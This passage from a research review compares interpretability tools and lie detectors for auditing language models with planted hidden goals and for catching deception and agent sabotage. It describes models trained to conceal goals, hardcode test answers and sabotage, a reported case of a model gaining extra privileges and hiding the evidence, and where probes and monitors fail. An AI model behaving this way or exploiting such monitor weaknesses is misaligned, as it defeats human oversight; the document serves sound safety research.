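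However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from 672 combinations of tool and model. The model was also one of 12 on which they had tuned the tools, including the threshold for filtering out incoherent SAE output. Activation oracles did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15. The case shows that SAEs can supply a missing idea, but it gives little reason to prefer them.

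Different tools worked better for other behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the investigator find this. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one.

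### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator, partly because full audits are too expensive to repeat after every small change to a tool. In one standalone test, they gave all of a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 at once and asked for ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a model that knew the behaviour judged each piece of output separately, and they counted the target models for which at least 10 per cent of the output was strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on standalone tests didn't help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

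In multitrait-multimethod terms, a standalone test and a full audit are two ways of measuring one construct, a tool's ability to reveal hidden behaviour. The gap between their results is therefore a failure of convergent validity, even though both use models with the same planted behaviours.

This is partly because the investigator often didn't use its tool. It never called text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but the investigator found these only about 15 per cent of the time with the plain version. When it could prefill responses, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

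Tools could also distract the investigator. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. It found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers to the test cases. The SAE identified units for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A judge who knew the answer would recognise the clue more easily, so the standalone test, which uses such a judge, may give a tool credit for hints that few investigators would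 follow.

If the investigator is mainly at fault, a more capable agent or an experienced person might get more from the same SAE output. The standalone scores would then be the better measure of the tool itself, and the audit scores would measure how well the tool works when Claude Haiku 4.5 uses it. But the inputs also differed. For SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, the standalone tests used activations from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received output from 50 prompts. Some tools might do better on one prompt than on a large and noisy collection, whoever reads the results. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same output to several investigators of different ability.

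### Tools that describe activations in words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested tools on three families of models that keep narrower secrets. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. The third gives advice that assumes the user's gender while denying that it knows it. A small language model reads a tool's output and an exchange with the target model, then guesses the secret.

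When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and for gender. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, and almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret then. That would be a problem for any method that reads activations, even one with a better decoder.

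As a control that more audits could use, they also extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret, and gave it to the guesser. On ordinary prompts this information generally didn't help, so the improvement in the main test came from something that fine-tuning had added to the model.

Prefilling did much better here than in AuditBench, where the plain version gave no improvement over chat. The training that taught AuditBench's models not to confess included prefilled replies, which may explain much of the difference. The ranking of tools therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers trained their models to resist.

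Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried a different approach on the same secrets. An activation oracle is a version of the target language model that learns to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation **v** from the target to the oracle's own activation **h**, after scaling it to the same length:

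**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

They then ask a question in ordinary language, such as what the secret word is. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, where the task is to describe a system prompt, classify a text or predict nearby words. None of the training activations come from a model with a planted secret.

The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. It also matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three families. An auditor can use an oracle without examples of the goal, so oracles are better suited than DAS to an open-ended search. But an auditor who asks for a secret word assumes there is one, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report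 that the oracle often guesses wrongly without expressing doubt.

Activation oracles thus outperformed SAEs and the logit lens both in AuditBench and on these secrets. This is modest convergent evidence, since the targets and scoring differed.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words without needing a question. One part writes the description, and a second part tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this method to 12 models with a secret word and reports that the descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. An auditor who didn't know the word would still have to pick it out from the rest of the descriptions.

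In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that resemble auditing tasks more closely. In one, the descriptions had to reveal information that the model seemed to have but couldn't reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's author. In another, a judge used the descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the score for recognising a book's historical period fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that repeating the input text may help reconstruction more than stating what the model has inferred from it.

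SAEs can do well in an audit when researchers already know how to provoke the behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. For each objective, they used transcripts that showed it to train a new SAE on the part of the activations that a reference set of features couldn't explain. Suppressing the units they found removed the planted behaviour completely and left the control answers unaffected. This is good evidence that SAEs can isolate a goal, but an auditor with no suspicions wouldn't have those transcripts.

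### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many model organisms reveal what they trained on even when they process unrelated text. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference in activations:

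**d**_*j* = average of (**h**_fine-tuned, *j* − **h**_original, *j*)

They then translated **d**_*j* into words and added it to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this produced words such as "Culinary" and text that resembled recipes, although the samples were unrelated to baking.

An agent given these results and five chances to question the models identified at least the broad subject of training for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 chances.

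Minder and colleagues treat this result as a warning about the test, even though it looks like a clear win for a white-box method. When every training example concerns one subject, the model can reduce its error by always shifting its activations towards that subject. Removing the shift made models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text, which is consistent with overfitting. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. If natural goals emerge from broad training, a method that depends on such traces might miss them.

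Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. When there was as much unrelated text as original text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated chat data, and white-box methods were unrealistically effective, so they added ten times as much unrelated data. Their weaker results for SAEs and the logit lens therefore depend partly on the training mixture, and nobody knows which mixture best represents a natural goal.

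Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more systematically. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military, in two small models. They used seven training methods and matched the resulting models on how often they showed each habit. Even so, the habits were far easier to detect in some models than in others. Activation oracles and steering usually did badly when the habit was worked into an existing stage of post-training, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise.

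The habit was harder still to identify in models that had learned it from another model organism's replies. Activation oracles identified it 16.3 per cent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models the researchers had trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the models trained on replies avoid the unnatural style of the original training data. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend as a remedy, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

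Which versions were easiest to read also depended on the interpretability method, so a benchmark that uses a single training recipe could favour one method by accident. The same problem appears in *How to train your model organism* (2026), where an agent searched for biases planted in clinical models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its success on age bias by 0.21.

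Rankings can also change when researchers compare a model with its earlier version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on models trained to give harmful advice, the activation differences of Minder and colleagues gave better results on average than either activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and Chua's team had found that activation oracles and activation differences worked about equally well on similar models. Such comparisons require an earlier version without the behaviour, which an outside auditor may not have. Szablewski and colleagues found that methods generally did worse without such a reference model.

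Planting a behaviour can have side effects too. In the first version of AuditBench, some KTO models finished their reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2 per cent of pairs had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator may still report genuine oddities that nobody planted, however, and receive no credit for them.

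### Audits of models in development

Model organisms can also test a developer's whole auditing process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sabotage models hadn't been trained to conceal their goal, so this test was easier than AuditBench. It also doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the result.

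Anthropic's researchers have also used natural language autoencoders to study behaviour that nobody planted. Bazzani and Mossing describe cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned one. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access privileges and then removed the evidence. In the descriptions of its activations, the clean-up appeared as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases are closer to what auditors worry about than a planted preference for Italian food is. But because there is no known answer to check against, researchers can't calculate how often the descriptions are wrong or how many similar cases they miss.

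Researchers can test some explanations without planting a behaviour in the model, by changing a prompt and checking whether the model responds as predicted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores interpretability tools by how much they improve such predictions, and cautions that success on planted behaviours may not transfer to natural ones. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of edited prompts no better than a reader with only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other situations. If so, a method could describe a model's current reasoning well and still not help an auditor predict when a hidden goal will affect its behaviour.

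## Which methods detect deception and harmful intent?

A deception detector scores a single reply for how likely it is to be deceptive. This is a narrower job than searching for a hidden goal, where an auditor has to work out what to look for. Researchers can test detectors much as they test probes for continents, by training them on labelled examples and testing them on new ones. The deception labels are less trustworthy than the continent labels because they depend on what the model believes. Most studies only try to detect lies, whatever the intent behind them.

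### How a high AUROC can go with poor recall

To evaluate a detector, researchers collect honest and dishonest replies. The detector is either a probe trained on some of these replies or a language model prompted to act as a judge, and researchers test it on replies from new situations. AUROC is the share of pairs, each containing one lie and one honest reply, in which the detector gives the lie the higher score. It doesn't require a threshold, but using the detector does, so many studies also report recall, the share of lies the detector flags, at a fixed rate of false alarms, often 1 per cent.

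Suppose a test has 100 lies and 1,000 honest replies. Ten of the lies get the highest scores. Next come 50 honest replies, perhaps because they discuss fraud, then the other 90 lies, and finally the remaining 950 honest replies. Ten lies outscore all 1,000 honest replies and 90 outscore 950 of them, so

AUROC = (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 950) / (100 × 1,000) = 0.955

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector can flag at most ten honest replies. The threshold then falls among the 50 high-scoring honest replies and above 90 of the lies, so recall is 10 per cent. On 100,000 replies that include 100 lies, it would catch about ten lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

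A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another. Researchers often set it on ordinary chat, where they assume nobody is lying. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of lies, scoring most of them above the honest replies in the same dataset. But all 139 lies scored below the threshold set on ordinary chat, so the probe flagged none of them.

### A linear probe and its replication

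Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed each of a set of true statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the model's activations in the two cases. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's outputs over all its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

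Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting the threshold reduced recall on a role-play dataset from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The probe is still useful at that level, but a monitor built on it would miss about one lie in four.

They also compared this probe with three other detectors. One is a probe trained on activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. The third is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. They scored all four by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

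When a prompt encouraged the lies, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had similar median scores, between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, scores fell to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe, 0.52 for the original linear probe and 0.50 for the unrelated-questions detector. The judge scored 0.82 on these models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used written reasoning to verify the lies.

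A further test helps explain the drop. Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, as some of the trained models do. The linear probe and the unrelated questions performed at chance on this model too, so they fail to detect this kind of lie whether or not training produced it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained models.

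The ranking of methods also depends on the model tested. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.84 on prompted lies and the judge scored 0.53, presumably because this model writes no reasoning for the judge to read.

### Do the rankings hold for other lies?

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on more varied lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. They compared a probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty, a probe applied after a follow-up question, a language model acting as a judge, and a reference probe trained on the benchmark's own examples. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary, the judge performed best overall, and the probes trained on instructions were near chance on most datasets at the benchmark's threshold. Only the reference probe detected lies in which a model denied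 knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of probe and a reference probe on four of these datasets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary logistic regression at two depths in the model, and of the reference probe at the greater depth.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Logistic, one fifth deep | Logistic, two thirds deep | Reference probe |
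|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | itself, for example claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The ranking of the six probes changes with the type of lie. At the shallower depth, their order on the convincing game correlates at 0.88 with their order on harm-pressure choice, but at −0.75 with the gender secret and −0.68 with the knowledge report (new calculations from the published scores). Logistic regression came first on the convincing game and last on the gender secret. Six probes is a small sample, and all six scored below chance on the gender secret and the knowledge report, so the rankings on those two datasets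 mostly compare probes that failed. The rankings would still mislead someone who chose a probe based on one dataset.

The reference probe's high scores suggest that the activations contain a usable signal, but that signal may not be of lying. In the Llama version of the knowledge report, a denial of knowledge is a strong clue that the reply is a lie, and a probe trained on the dataset can learn that clue. Some labels are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the harm-pressure choice data for Llama, its classifications differed from 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" labels.

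Matching the probe to the type of deception doesn't solve the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for different types of deception and tested them on ten datasets. Even choosing the best of these probes for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average AUROC of 0.797. A generic probe had already scored 0.984 on the convincing game.

Cadenza Labs' July 2026 contest, *Aletheia's Quest*, ranked detectors by their average AUROC on datasets the teams hadn't seen. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the teams, gives scores for six baseline detectors on two validation datasets, each covering three model families. On the first dataset, a judge averaged 0.96 and the best probe 0.75. On the second, no baseline averaged above 0.57. The rank correlation between the baselines' average scores on the two datasets is 0.09, but scores on the second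 are so close to chance that much of their order is probably noise.

Al Zami and colleagues evaluated their own detectors on both Liars' Bench and the contest's data. The detectors use the persona direction, built from honest and deceptive role-play, and the direction for what the model knows.

| Detector | Liars' Bench, AUROC | Liars' Bench, recall at 1% false alarms | Contest, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
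| Persona and knowledge directions together | 0.906 | 0.38 | 0.657 |
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.705 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.21 | – |
| Probe trained on instructed statements | 0.778 | 0.32 | 0.784 |

The Liars' Bench figures are averages over five datasets for Llama-3.3-70B. The knowledge direction has a higher AUROC than the trained probe but lower recall. In the contest, the three detectors with scores ranked in the reverse of their Liars' Bench order. The contest used different language models as well as different lies, so the type of lie may not be the only reason for the reversal. Including the models' written reasoning in the scored tokens raised the combined detector's score from 0.657 to 0.758, so the choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of method.

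Judges did well in the contest. EleutherAI's final white-box entry relied mainly on a judge and the suspect model's assessment of its own transcript, and used a linear probe only in special cases. It averaged 0.945 on the validation data, and another team overtook it on the last day. But training a judge for the task may add little. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on lies from open models and found that the fine-tuned models barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar cases. Larger prompted models often did better.

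### Sabotage by agents

The best results for probes come from a much larger training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Half contain a false statement that contradicts something the model can be expected to know, usually a fact stated earlier in the conversation. They trained four kinds of probe, from a linear one to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, and tested them on agents carrying out computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

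On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap in recall was much wider. On the largest Qwen model, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a probe's recall for steps taken after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

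The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it read activations from a model that had processed the system prompt, which the text monitors couldn't see. However, the probe had to do more than detect a secret instruction, because the harmless examples included earlier steps from the same runs. The best probes also outperformed the agent's own tendency to answer yes or no to the added question, even though the agent had the instruction in its context.

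The choice of probe usually mattered less than the data. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3 was an exception: the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98, and the linear probe scored 0.89. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the researchers ran out of training examples.

### SAEs and harmful intent

Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers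 that used more units could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

This agrees with the probing study on 113 datasets, where SAE probes gave no consistent advantage. For deception, Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE units and ordinary activations from Gemma-2-27B performed about equally well. That somewhat weakens the negative result but doesn't make a case for SAEs, since a method can easily match a baseline that often fails.

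The intent in DeepMind's test was also the user's, and it was written into the prompt. Recognising a request for a weapon is closer to classifying a topic than to discovering that a model is concealing something. The linear probe's success is encouraging for filtering requests, but it provides little evidence about which method would reveal a model's own intentions.

### What are the detectors responding to?

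Lies in a test set usually come with other cues, such as an instruction to lie, a role or a particular wording. A detector can score well by picking up any of these cues instead of the lie. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the detector needs discriminant validity, meaning that its scores should correlate more strongly with lying than with the cues. Researchers can check this with test cases where one occurs without the other.

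*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a lie detector's performance on instructed and unprompted lies. The detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on unprompted ones. At the threshold in use, it flagged only 9 per cent of unprompted lies on an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter one. The detector may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Some unprompted falsehoods may also have been less deliberate, which would make them harder for any lie detector to catch.

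von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a more detailed set of controls on probes from earlier work. They gave three language models prompts to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 replies. In the basic test, the true answers come from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the controlled version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

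Three more tests reverse a usual association with truth:

- For likelihood, earlier examples reward false answers, so that the model finds the false answer more probable.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- For compliance, the model must answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

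The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more truthful than every false one, and 0 means the reverse.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
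| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, as chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
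| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking changes when replies with different labels share a prompt. For the nine earlier probes, the rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.52 (calculated for this report). The "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.90 to 0.33, while the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changes. In that probe's training data, as in the shared-prompt test, the prompt gave no clue to the right label.

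The most damaging results are on compliance, where eight of the nine earlier probes usually ranked the wrong sum in the correct brackets as more truthful than the correct sum in the wrong brackets. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, scored 0.96 on compliance but 0.00 on persona belief.

The role-play results need more cautious interpretation because von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. Someone who wants to detect an intention to mislead might prefer a detector that ignores this reply. For that purpose, a low score in the shared-prompt column reflects a different definition of lying as much as a faulty probe. This doesn't explain low scores on the compliance test, which involves no role-play.

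The new probe did well partly because its creators designed its training data to break these associations, though they expect other confounders to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.17 with a shared prompt.

Judges can also rely on shortcuts. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. EleutherAI then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply couldn't reveal which denials were false, but three judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself was an even better predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own ability to answer a question to estimate whether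 the suspect could. This is reasonable for trivia but wouldn't help detect a goal that only the suspect has.

Al Zami and colleagues ran the corresponding test on activations, using identically worded denials, and got mixed results. The knowledge direction helped on some models, but the persona direction mostly did not. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a stronger result for hidden goals. They had two models trained to have different goals deny the same goal, so one was lying and the other was honest. With the written reasoning removed, their most complex probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The activations came from differently trained models, so some other difference between the models might have contributed to this result.

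A second comparison avoids this by contrasting a single model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it lacks, though the topics then differ. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on such models. But a much simpler detector, which questions the model and compares the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The large dataset and complex probe therefore gave no clear advantage on this task.

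The eighth model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to paying customers. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, when the prompt described the user as a paying customer, but only 2 per cent of them when it described the user as being on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free users and that this character may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag a lie, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still have missed the goal.

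## Do factual rankings predict safety rankings?

None of the studies described so far ran the same methods on both factual attributes and hidden goals, so comparing the two rankings requires putting results from separate studies in one table.

The factual scores below are MIB's average accuracies for continents in Gemma-2, except the probe's score, which comes from RAVEL. The probing and steering scores come from AxBench, and the audit results come from AuditBench. The deception scores are AUROCs from tests of lie detectors. A dash means none of these studies tested the combination.

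| Method family | Factual intervention | Ordinary probing | Steering | Hidden-goal audit | Deception detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | – | – | – | – |
| Masking on neurons | 66 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear probes | 49 (RAVEL) | 0.940 | 0.098 | – | 0.84 on one kind of lie, 0.13 on another |
| SAEs | 64 | 0.695 to 0.917 | 0.157 to 0.165 | little benefit over chat | about the same as ordinary activations |
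| Steering vectors | – | 0.912 to 0.942 | 0.026 to 0.543 | from well below chat to among the best white-box tools | – |
| Activation oracles | – | – | – | among the best white-box tools | – |
| Black-box prompting | – | 0.929 | 0.894 | 36% with chat, 52 to 58% with scaffolding | 0.96 on one dataset, at most 0.57 on another |

Sixteen of the 35 cells are empty, and only SAEs have a result in every column.

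### Why the table can't give a correlation

Correlating factual rankings with audit rankings requires several method families with both scores, but only SAEs have both. Two families, probes and SAEs, have results for both factual intervention and deception. However, a rank correlation across two families can only be +1 or −1, unless there is a tie.

AxBench's steering task and AuditBench have three families of methods in common: SAEs, steering vectors and prompting. Three families can finish in six orders, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. In AuditBench, scaffolded prompting did best, followed by prefill-based steering and then SAEs. The correlation between this order and AxBench's depends on which method represents steering vectors. It is 1 with ReFT-r1, which came second of nine methods on AxBench's steering task, and 0.5 with the supervised steering vector, which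 came last.

Filling in the empty cells wouldn't show whether factual rankings predict safety rankings, because the columns also differ in model size and training data. MIB's factual scores come from a model with 2 billion parameters, and AuditBench's scores come from one with 70 billion. MIB gave its methods 100,000 training examples for the city attributes, and AxBench gave its supervised methods 144 per concept. AuditBench's investigator had no labelled examples of the behaviour.

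Benchmarks can even use the same method name for different procedures. In MIB, a mask trained on activation swaps chose the SAE units. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the target model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active SAE units at each token. A language model then removed units that responded only to low-level features such as syntax, and discarded every token whose remaining units had no common theme. The investigator read what was left. A bad AuditBench result could therefore come from the SAE, the filter or the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffolding matters as much as the underlying technique, although they expect this to change as agents improve.

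### Concept, scoring procedure or information?

A method might do well in one column and badly in another because the columns test different concepts, use scoring procedures that reward different things, or give the method different information, such as labels or the concept's name. A few comparisons in the table change only one of these factors.

AxBench scores the linear probe on recognising concepts and on steering, using the same concepts, labels and language models for both. The probe ranks second of nine methods at recognising a concept but eighth at steering, so the difference must come from the scoring procedure. In the deception tests, only the kind of lie varied. Probes of the same type, trained and scored in the same way, did well when a model lied about itself but far worse than chance when a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A probe's score therefore also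 depends on the concept and on the wording that happens to accompany it.

There is one such comparison for information, in AxBench, which chose SAE units either by their public labels or with the help of training examples. The examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. So the value of extra information depends on the procedure, and a study that varied only the information or only the procedure could miss this.

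The other patterns are harder to explain. SAEs do poorly in most columns. Masks on SAE units did no better than masks on neurons in most of MIB, SAEs usually lost to methods trained on labels in AxBench and on the 113 classification datasets, and they added little to AuditBench's investigations. These tests differ in both the concepts they cover, from continents to secret loyalties, and their procedures, from activation swaps to blind audits, so the results could be read as convergent evidence that SAEs are weak.

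However, the tests compare SAEs with different alternatives. In MIB, SAEs lose to DAS, and in the classification tests they lose to probes on the original activations. AuditBench tests whether an investigator who can already chat with the model does better when also given SAE output. A method could be much worse than DAS at isolating continents and still give the investigator a useful hint during a conversation.

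Outside the audits, SAEs' competitors learned from labelled examples of a named concept, and this extra information is a good explanation for the results. It can't explain the audit results, because activation oracles had no labels for the behaviour either and still did better than SAEs. The investigator could also miss a clue in the SAE output, which caused some of the failures, but nobody has measured how many.

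SAEs did help in some audits, most clearly that of a model opposed to AI regulation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains this pattern by what researchers already know. The Google DeepMind team considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. This fits the table, but it doesn't make SAEs the best choice for an open-ended search, since activation oracles and scaffolded prompting did better on the anti-regulation model, also without being given the behaviour's name.

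The kind of goal may matter as well. The public labels of SAE units tend to describe words and subjects, and AI regulation is a subject. No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which depends on who is asking. Two behaviours are too few to establish this difference, but if it holds up, goals that resemble topics may be closer to factual attributes such as continents than to other goals.

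DAS has no audit score because an investigator who doesn't know the goal can't supply the training pairs that DAS needs. The scoring procedure may account for part of DAS's lead on continents. No one has tested whether goals are harder for DAS than continents when the labels are equally good, so the missing score shouldn't count as a low one.

Prompting does well at steering and in audits, but it means naming a concept for the model in AxBench, questioning a model blindly in AuditBench, and judging transcripts in deception detection. Success at one of these is little reason to expect success at another. Still, these results set a baseline that more complicated methods have to beat.

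### The case for methods that are best in general

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to show which localization methods tend to be best "in general, regardless of downstream application". They argue that researchers had been comparing new methods with old ones using ad hoc measures that might not generalise. Common tasks, fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set let researchers tell whether the field is progressing. Many approaches to AI safety depend on locating something in a model, so a better localization method could help with all of them, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.

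The benchmark is meant to be broad, so its tasks vary in type of reasoning, difficulty and answer format. Two of the four original tasks were already popular in interpretability research. The other two were included because they weren't, to avoid rewarding methods tuned to familiar examples.

The tasks are similar in ways that matter for safety, even though they involve varied reasoning. Each has a correct answer that the researchers know, and in the concept track they removed every example that the model got wrong. A hidden goal might show up in the replies that such a filter removes.

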